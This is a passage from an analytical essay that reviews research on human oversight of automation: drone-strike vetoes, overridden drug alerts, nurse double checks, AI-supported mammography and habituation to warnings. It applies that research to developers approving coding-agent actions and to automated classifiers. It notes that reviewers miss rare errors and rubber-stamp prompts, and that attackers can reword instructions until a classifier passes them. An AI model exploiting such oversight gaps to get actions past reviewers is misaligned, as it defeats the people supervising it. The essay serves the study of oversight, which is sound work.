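Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment that counted one kind of error directly. Twelve people, recruited for their military, pilot or unmanned-aircraft experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft that were to strike a list of targets. Sometimes a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft fired at it. In the exception condition, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. In the other three conditions, operators armed and fired the weapons themselves with different amounts of help. One group had a text table of the schedule, another had a colour-coded timeline, and the third had the timeline plus warnings and suggestions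 about busy periods ahead.

Operators wrongly destroyed eight targets in all, seven of them in the busier of each person's two sessions. The exception group and the text-table group made more of these errors than the two groups that had timelines and fired their own weapons, but the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias in the exception group, which appeared content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest list.

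That may be right, but eight errors are too few to establish it. Each condition had three people, each with nominally five opportunities to fire at a removed target, for a total of 15. If one arrangement doubled the true rate of wrong strikes from 10% to 20%, and every opportunity was independent, an experiment of this size would still show no increase about 30% of the time. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because errors by the same person are likely to be related.

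The text-table group's results also complicate a simple argument for human control. This group fired every weapon themselves, as the timeline groups did, but made more errors. If the difference is real, the format of the schedule mattered as well as who fired the weapons.

The exception group also did best on questions about what was currently happening, although this result was also not statistically significant. With less to do, they had more time to watch the screens. Yet they still let the computer hit the wrong targets, despite having a good general picture of the mission. To prevent a wrong strike, an operator had to connect one chat message with a particular box, possibly some minutes later. A developer has the same problem if they tell an agent midway through a task not to touch a certain folder and then have to notice the one command in fifty that touches it.

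In this experiment, the group whose condition Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to consent performed worst when the workload was high. This group received warnings about future busy periods. Its members kept asking to postpone strikes to relieve those periods, and the requests created more work. They also treated distant, uncertain bottlenecks as just as likely as imminent ones. The result disagrees with Ruff's first study, but it doesn't show that consent itself is harmful, because this group also had a distracting display.

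*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, performance improved while the automation worked, but people lost situation awareness and coped less well when it failed. These losses were most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them.

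An agent crosses that boundary whether it waits for approval or runs a command at once, because in both cases it has selected the action. If the boundary is in the right place, much of the damage to human awareness comes from letting the agent decide what to do, and restoring the prompt would not undo that part. Removing the prompt goes further in the same direction and takes away the human's chance to refuse.

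Imperfect automation can also be useful. In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, McCarley and Wickens cite work in which automation with a reliability above roughly 0.80 still helped people with the automated task and with other tasks they were doing at the same time. They warn against treating 0.80 as a fixed threshold, and it would be a poor guide to the reliability an agent needs at each step. An agent that is 80% reliable on each of 20 independent steps completes all 20 without an error in only about 1% of tasks.

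### From cockpits to software agents

The automation surprised the pilots in these experiments despite their extensive training. Olson reports that most pilots in one survey had experienced such surprises, and that pilots sometimes can't recall what they learned in training when an unusual situation calls for it. Someone who started using a coding agent last month is unlikely to do better. Developers do have an advantage over pilots, because they can often read the exact command or code change before it takes effect, and can take as long as they like. Many other users of agents lack this advantage because they can't read commands or code.

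A cockpit shows altitude, speed and heading continuously, which helps pilots notice drift, and proposals like the one from Dekker and Woods build on that display. Most of what an agent does has no such gauge, and an action like deleting a folder has no gradual change to notice. Agents do share a problem with the flight management computer, which holds a great deal of information but shows very little of it at once. Olson calls this the keyhole property. Pilots have to realise that they need a piece of information and then remember where to find it, and so does a developer who has to approve a push.

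Failures were also far more common in these experiments than in normal flying. Every one of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict, whereas Olson puts the accident rate of commercial aviation at less than two per million departures. People doing visual searches miss many more targets when targets are rare, so pilots on routine flights probably miss a larger share of conflicts than pilots in the simulator did. Software agents make mistakes much more often than certified autopilots, so the simulator may be a better comparison than routine flying for their more common errors. For rare and serious errors, such as destroying a production database, the simulator results probably overstate how many a human overseer would catch.

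Pilots also face time pressure that people supervising software agents often don't. Time pressure made the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study worse at detecting conflicts, and a pilot can't stop the aircraft in mid-air to think, whereas a coding agent that needs approval waits. Per-action confirmation should therefore work better for software than for flying, unless the user rushes to finish the task. Monitoring should work worse for software because agents usually don't wait for a veto, while the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had up to 30 seconds to veto a strike. This is partly offset because many software actions are reversible. For example, a developer can restore an earlier version of a file the next day.

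People who recognise an error may still be unable to stop it. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode that directed the aircraft to climb while the pilots were trying to land. They knew something was wrong but couldn't work out what the automation was doing, and its design at the time didn't let them override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A developer who interrupts an agent is usually in a better position than the pilots were, but the interruption may not reach a job the agent has already started on another machine.

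In Cummings and Mitchell's busier sessions, one overloaded operator concentrated on two of the four aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four together, left one circling for nearly five minutes without noticing, and missed six. Two operators are too few to show which strategy is better, but a developer running four agents has to make the same choice. Without approval prompts, an agent that has gone wrong does nothing to attract the developer's attention, whereas with them it at least stops and waits when its next action needs approval.

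Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unacceptable where a wrong action has severe consequences, such as the release of a weapon, but more suitable for reconnaissance. Their experiment is too small for its detection figures to support that rule. A better reason for it is that an inattentive operator only delays a strike under management by consent, but can let a mistaken one go ahead under management by exception.

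## What has medicine learned from ignored alerts, double checks and removed human readings?

Hospitals provide data on far more caught and missed errors than flight simulators do. Doctors dismiss millions of electronic drug warnings, nurses routinely check each other's work, and a Swedish trial removed one of the two radiologists who normally read a mammogram. Reviewers can often determine later whether a prescription was dangerous or a cancer was present, so they can count misses as well as refusals.

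### Drug alerts that prescribers override

When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and may interrupt with an alert, for example that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the drug interacts with another one. The doctor can accept the alert by changing the order, or override it and carry on. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million medicines at two Saudi hospitals, where prescribers overrode 95% of them. Orders for inpatients set off more than three alerts per medicine.

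Overriding an alert is a mistake only if the alert was right. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors later checked patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. They judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Prescribers' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

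One of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, illustrates how little an override rate shows about how often prescribers wrongly dismiss alerts. Prescribers treating outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about the patient's kidney function. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. So prescribers wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. Allergy alerts are often wrong because the record is out of date or the patient has since tolerated the drug, and a more attentive doctor would still override those alerts.

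A high share of appropriate overrides does not imply a high detection rate either. According to *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or concerned risks that doctors were already managing. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have an appropriate-override rate of 91% but would miss every alert that justified action.

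When a study also reports acceptances, we can roughly estimate the detection rate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care, of which prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers examined 496 overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, then, prescribers accepted 40 and overrode about 41 rightly and 19 wrongly. If every accepted alert was a real problem, prescribers acted on 40 of the 59 alerts that mattered, or 68%, which is much better than one might assume from the 60% override rate. The estimate is shaky because the 496 overrides came from the prescribers who overrode most often and some of the accepted alerts were probably false alarms. It also leaves out prescribing errors that triggered no alert.

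### Alerts ranked by severity

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two teaching hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital tiered its alerts, varying their form with the severity of the interaction, and the other did not. Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the untiered one. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% at the untiered one.

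Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) explains that the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital were hard stops, which prevented the prescriber from continuing with the order. A hard stop is an automated check that works even if nobody reads it, so the 100% figure is not evidence that prescribers were paying attention. Only 0.2% of the alerts were hard stops, about 64 in the year of the study. The 34% figure is more informative about people, because it comes from a setting where prescribers could continue past the most severe class of warning, and they did so about two times in three. Some of those overrides may have been justified, and a hard stop would have prevented them too, so hard stops suit only drug combinations that are almost never right.

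Second-tier alerts are a fairer test of attention because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers accepted 29% of these alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on the same comparison, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because its prescribers were interrupted by fewer alerts and were less tired of them. That's plausible, but other differences between the hospitals could also explain the gap. Paterno and colleagues also didn't measure whether the additional acceptances were correct, so prescribers at the tiered hospital may have accepted more false alarms too.

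The content of alerts may matter as much as their form. Patient Safety Solutions compares two outpatient studies. In one, the alerts came from a commercial set of rules, and prescribers accepted 9% of interaction alerts and were only slightly more likely to accept the severe ones. In the other, the rules were probably more clinically focused, and prescribers accepted 67% of the alerts that interrupted them.

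In these studies, software warns prescribers about medicines they have chosen, whereas at an agent's approval prompt, a developer checks an action the software has chosen. Prescribers know the reasons for their orders, which helps them recognise a bad alert but may also make them reluctant to change their decision. The developer starts with less knowledge of the reasons and less attachment to the decision.

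Drug alerts appear only when a rule has found something suspicious, while per-action confirmation also asks developers to approve ordinary work. Even if only one drug alert in eleven matters, the proportion is probably much lower among the commands a developer approves. Developers therefore probably have more reason than doctors to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

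Clinicians often dismiss alerts, but in other circumstances they follow the software too readily. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients. In every case, one of the requested medicines was clearly dangerous for that patient, and in one case it was potentially lethal. The students had no checking software for three of the cases. In another three, the software flagged the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The students could look up every medicine in a standard reference, and the researchers told them always to check the alerts against it.

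| Checking software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld the safe medicine |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students had the same reference in all three conditions, yet they missed many more dangerous medicines with faulty software than with none. Interruptions and longer, more complicated cases made no significant difference. The false alert may explain part of the effect, since a student who had just dealt with one warning might have assumed the problem was solved. Lyell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to refute it. Olson likewise described pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error.

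These figures don't mean that the students would be better off without the software. Suppose that it catches a share *p* of dangerous prescriptions, and that students miss 8.3% of the ones it catches and 77.8% of the ones it doesn't. Their overall miss rate is then

0.083*p* + 0.778(1 − *p*)

which falls below the unaided 49.1% once *p* exceeds 41%. With software that caught 80%, students would miss 22% of dangerous prescriptions, less than half as many as on their own. The calculation assumes that people rely on bad software as much as on good software. They probably don't, at least once they have seen it fail a few times.

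Adding software makes people a less effective backup. Without software, students caught 51% of the dangerous medicines. When they had software and it missed a dangerous medicine, they caught it only 22% of the time. Anthropic's trial with planted commands suggested that a person and a classifier miss the same errors partly because some errors are hard for both. The students' results suggest another reason, which is that people look less carefully because the software is there. A company that measures how well its developers review an agent's work and then adds an automated check can't assume that the developers will keep reviewing as well.

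### Experience and training

Radiologists also did worse when given wrong suggestions, though medical students might be unusually easy to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how accurate the same radiologists would have been without suggestions.

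Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks, some of which were false. On the scans with false marks, the marks cut the share that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The difference from Dratsch's result could be due to chance, since each percentage comes from just 30 readings, or to false marks on a scan being easier to dismiss than a wrong overall rating.

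Two recent trials used advice from language models, which is closer to what a person overseeing an agent has to judge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for 22 of them the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations on three cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

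Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These scores understate the effect of wrong advice because they average over all six cases, and only three contained planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the three that contained them. This trial also had no group working without the model, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

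A later trial tested a way to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating. The ratings came from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

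The result is encouraging for using a second model to direct a person's attention instead of replacing the person. But it does not show whether the physicians examined the doubtful cases more closely or just relied on the traffic light. If they relied on the light, they would miss any error that all the models shared. The confidence interval also includes improvements too small to matter much.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access failed to benefit from advice that was mostly good. More scepticism wouldn't necessarily have helped them. It only changes an overseer's criterion, meaning how readily they judge something to be an error. To improve their sensitivity,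 meaning their ability to tell errors from correct output, overseers need knowledge or evidence of their own.

### Two nurses and one medicine

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. That is a reduction of only 29%, and the researchers who measured it doubted that it mattered clinically.

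*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers produce fewer errors than one. Most of its studies either didn't define an independent double check or didn't look at whether nurses carried one out, so the poor results could mean either that a second person adds little or that hospitals seldom had a real second check.

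There is some evidence that double checks are often incomplete. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise with planted errors, found that participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the nurses confirm the details together. The signature on the form can be the same for both. Staff may also be less careful because somebody else shares the responsibility.

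A developer's check of an agent's approval prompt is usually primed. The developer reads a description such as "Run the test suite" before, or instead of, the command itself, and so expects the command to match it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is more like an independent checker in this respect, because it doesn't see the agent's explanations.

One Australian hospital went back to requiring one nurse instead of two for several kinds of medicine, including cancer drugs and variable doses of insulin. According to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*, staff reported four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. The difference was not significant, but the counts are too small to rule out a large change. If the hospital gave about the same number of medicines in both periods, the error rate could have fallen steeply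 or more than tripled.

Even a larger study of the same kind would miss some errors, because incident reports include only those that somebody notices, and the second nurse was one of the people who might have noticed. Without that nurse, the number of errors could rise while the number of reports stayed the same or fell. A company that drops approval prompts and then counts complaints about its agents would have the same problem. It needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on the check it has removed.

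### Removing one of two radiologists

Breast screening provides such a measure, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested screening with fewer human readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final outcome.

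Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

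The table combines the final results of Gommers and colleagues with figures from the trial's earlier analyses, which Sánchez summarises. The recall and false-positive rates are for the first 80,033 women.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
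| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Giving every woman in the AI group one reader instead of two would have cut it by 50%, so roughly nine in ten of them must have had only one.

An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. It corresponds to an agent's error that gets past every check and is discovered later. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that the new arrangement doesn't let many more cancers through, but doesn't establish that it lets fewer through.

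The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers wouldn't have surfaced in the following two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some of them may never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial's analyses didn't measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

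*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports Norwegian data that may help explain how fewer human readings could do at least about as well. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected and to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. The software's misses therefore overlapped only partly with the radiologists', and the two together could catch more than either alone. Even when the score is high, a radiologist still has to see the cancer and recall the woman. The arrangement is most likely to miss cancers with lower scores, because one radiologist now reads those mammograms instead of two.

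At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group, and two read those that the software rated most suspicious. The trial removed a reader and gave the remaining one a new tool at the same time, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Its design resembles a team that used to have two people approve each of an agent's actions and now has one. It didn't test what happens when an individual developer replaces per-action confirmation with an automated check, which leaves no human reviewing each action.

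Sánchez also describes a trial nearer to that case, in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. These results met the targets set in advance for approval by the US regulator. The break-even condition requires the software to do better than the specialist would have done, which meeting those targets does not show.

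Screening is also an unusually favourable setting for an automated check. The software looks for the same thing in every mammogram, and developers can train it on old images whose outcomes they know. An agent's harmful actions vary widely, and whether a command is harmful can depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. An attacker can also reword an instruction until a classifier lets it through, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have. Even in medicine, one system's success doesn't mean the next will work. In one independent test that Sánchez reviewed, a sepsis-warning model already used in hospitals scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

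The mammography figures may be more realistic for agents than the cockpit experiments, because cancer is rare among the women screened. In the AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Under standard double reading, two specialists with no other task still missed about a quarter of such cancers, although some may not have been visible yet. A lone developer who approves commands between other jobs has worse conditions for finding something equally rare, even if a dangerous command is sometimes easier to recognise than a small tumour.

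The human check that remains may also get worse with time. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations in which the doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a company that drops approval prompts and later restores them shouldn't expect its developers to catch as many errors as they did before.

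## Why do people stop reading repeated software warnings?

Doctors who override a drug alert can often give a reason, but computer users frequently dismiss a warning without reading it. One cause is habituation, which affects careful people as well as careless ones.

### How habituation works

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) set out the usual theory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and unconsciously compares each later warning with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning, but attention recovers when a warning differs. The model also fades if the warning doesn't appear for a while, so some attention returns.

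This comparison depends on how similar the warnings look, regardless of how important each one is. A coding agent's approval prompts have the same layout and answer choices, and often differ only in a line or two of text. A prompt to approve a forced push therefore looks much like the forty prompts for test runs before it. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

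Habituation can also carry over from a familiar prompt to a new one that resembles it, which psychologists call generalisation. Böhme and Köpsell found indirect evidence of this in *Trained to accept?* (2010). They tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent.

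Böhme and Köpsell presume that compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click accept, but their experiment didn't cover the years when that training would have happened. Some people may instead have accepted a dialog that looked like a licence because they thought the program wouldn't run otherwise.

### What brain scans and eye movements show

In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to observe habituation directly. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres fell sharply when people saw the same warnings again, and fell less for repeated pictures of ordinary programs. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a later study by the same group, found a large drop by the second exposure.

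Those studies couldn't show whether a night's rest undoes the effect, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day, every participant saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others four times with a different look each time, such as a red background or a jiggling box. An eye tracker counted fixations, the points where a person's gaze rests.

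Each time a warning reappeared, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations on average, or about 0.76 fewer over a day's three repeats. They regained only about half of that loss (0.37) overnight, so the average fell from 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Changing a warning's look slowed the decline but didn't increase the overnight recovery.

The drop of about a fifth in fixations may not matter much, because someone who recognises a warning at a glance can look at it less and still respond correctly. The participants were also lying in a scanner and rating the severity of pictures, and they made no decisions about a real computer.

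### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues then tested whether people's decisions get worse too. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they could supposedly lose their course credit if they installed too many forbidden apps.

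The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings per weekday. At the start, they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%.

In the experiment's statistical model, each warning a person saw lowered their odds of refusing the next forbidden app by about 2.7%, or 1.2% if the warnings kept changing appearance. The effect per warning is small, but the average participant saw about 70, and a busy coding agent could produce that many prompts in a day. The experiment doesn't show whether prompts packed into one day have the same effect, or where the decline would level off.

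The study rules out two other explanations. The forbidden permissions appeared in 37% of the warnings, which is too often for the low-prevalence effect, in which people doing a visual search miss rare targets. The students also remembered which permissions were dangerous. At the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

A "crying wolf" effect, in which people ignore warnings because the danger never materialises, is harder to rule out. Nobody who installed a forbidden app came to any harm. Vance and colleagues reply that this was also true of the group with changing warnings, which went on refusing most forbidden apps. That is a good argument that the warnings' appearance caused the 21-point gap between the groups. But it doesn't explain why the group with changing warnings also lost 11 points, which could be due to crying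 wolf, habituation or impatience with the task.

The results also don't show whether changing the appearance made people better at telling forbidden apps from safe ones. The researchers measured only how often people refused forbidden apps, and a jiggling red box might make people refuse more safe apps too.

A break from warnings seems to have helped. The odds of refusing a forbidden app were about twice as high after a day or more without them, though the result would narrowly miss statistical significance on a stricter two-sided test.

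### Permission lists that few people read

Habituation applies to people who once read a warning and then stopped, but many people never read it at all. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched others install an app. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the final page before installation. In each study, 17% of people looked at the list.

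Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in the second study, ten had never noticed that the page listed permissions. Another ten knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of them volunteered that they used to look and had stopped. Habituation is a good explanation for those three but a weaker one for the ten who had never noticed the list, although those ten may have learned from other software to skip whatever appears before an installation.

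Reading the permission list would often not have helped. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. In the observed group, 9 of 25 people could correctly say whether an app on their own phone could send text messages, which is no better than guessing. One of those who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps.

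People who refuse an app because of its permissions may still not understand them. Five of the 25 participants could describe a time they had rejected an app for this reason. When Felt and colleagues asked these five to explain the permissions of an app they used, one got none right and another got two out of seven.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Browser warnings have a much better record. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing. Malware warnings are about sites that can infect a computer, and phishing warnings are about sites that trick people into giving up passwords. A certificate warning means that the browser can't verify a site's identity, perhaps because of an attack but often because the site is set up badly. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to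 reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The figures come from people who had agreed to share usage data, and these people might behave differently from other users. But the data reflect real browsing, whereas in one earlier laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through warnings.

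The malware and phishing warnings were rare. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged 2.8 in about five weeks, fewer than the students in the app experiment saw on a typical weekday. The warnings were also clear, since they filled the whole page, named a danger and discouraged the user from continuing. They were almost always right, because the list of dangerous sites they relied on had a negligible false-alarm rate.

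A warning's accuracy probably matters more than its rarity. Chrome's certificate warnings were only slightly more frequent than the malware warnings, at 3.7 per affected installation, but people clicked through them about three times as often. Many of the certificate warnings were probably false alarms, and someone who has clicked through one to reach a familiar site has good reason to do so again.

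The data don't support the idea that people heeded these warnings because getting past them took effort. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, but people clicked through more often in Chrome. For a certificate warning, Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one. However, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third, and Akhawe and Felt don't believe that the extra clicks explain the difference in how often people clicked through in the two browsers.

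Part of that gap may come from how click-throughs are counted. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. Chrome would record nine click-throughs in ten warnings (90%) and Firefox one in two (50%), for identical behaviour. Approval rates for coding agents have the same problem. When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a harmless command, later approvals of that command are no longer counted, so the approval rate falls even though the developer is no more careful.

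Technical skill doesn't necessarily make developers heed warnings. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings and Windows users 9%, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People who used early test versions of the browsers also clicked through several kinds of warning more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks. However, they inferred skill from the choice of software, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning.

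An approval prompt for a coding agent lacks most of what made the malware warnings effective. It appears often, and the action is usually harmless. Refusing is also more disruptive, because a developer who refuses a command holds up their own work, while somebody who turns back from a malware site can often find what they want elsewhere.

### Three failures behind one approval

Suppose three developers each approve a forced push that will overwrite a colleague's changes, and the log contains the same entry for all three. The first approves it without reading the command. The second reads the command but doesn't know what the force option does. The third knows what it does and goes ahead because the colleague's changes look unimportant.

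The developer who didn't read the prompt failed to pay attention (*a* in the earlier formula), so adding more explanation to it won't help. The remedy is to show fewer prompts and make the important ones look different. Felt and colleagues recommend dropping warnings about low risks, because people learn from them that all warnings are unimportant. Changing the appearance of prompts also helps, at least for three weeks. Vance and colleagues needed 16 designs, which they rotated every four days, and a software company would have to keep changing its designs for years.

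Another option is to make the safe answer more prominent, which can work even on people who read little. In an online experiment with 3,947 people in France, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) found that highlighting the button to decline cookies substantially affected decisions, contrary to earlier results. When Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to steer people towards leaving, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Neither change necessarily made people better at judging the risk. Nearly every action covered by a coding agent's prompts is harmless, so highlighting "no" could mostly produce needless refusals.

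A developer who read the command without understanding it needs a prompt that states the consequence. Changing the prompt's appearance would only draw attention to the same obscure text. Felt and colleagues suggest replacing "full Internet access" with something like "use your data plan", and a prompt for the forced push could read "this will delete two changes that your colleague made today". If the approver still can't judge the action, somebody else has to approve it.

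The developer who understood the risk and accepted it may have been right, in which case nothing needs fixing. If the developer accepted it because earlier warnings had proved false, the remedy is to reduce false alarms. If the harm would fall on someone else, as it does here, a better prompt is unlikely to change the decision. In that case, the team needs either a rule that the developer can't waive or the colleague's consent.

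Choosing the right remedy requires more evidence than the log of approvals. Response times are one clue, since half a second is too short to read a long command. Böhme and Köpsell used them to separate considered answers from automatic ones. Researchers can also ask people afterwards what a warning was about. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a certificate warning, and only one participant could later tell the researchers what it said.

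Some people pay attention to a warning and still click through it. About a fifth of the Firefox users who bypassed a certificate warning first unticked the box that would have made the exception permanent. They had evidently noticed the option and decided to accept the risk only once.

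## How often do people refuse a coding agent's harmful action when asked?

The most reliable way to measure how often people refuse harmful actions is to plant some and count the refusals. When Anthropic did this in 2026, 13.6% of 1,053 people refused. In a smaller experiment on everyday errands, people refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. Surveys and usage data suggest that developers at work often approve actions without much scrutiny, but neither source measures the refusal rate directly.

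### One dangerous command per session

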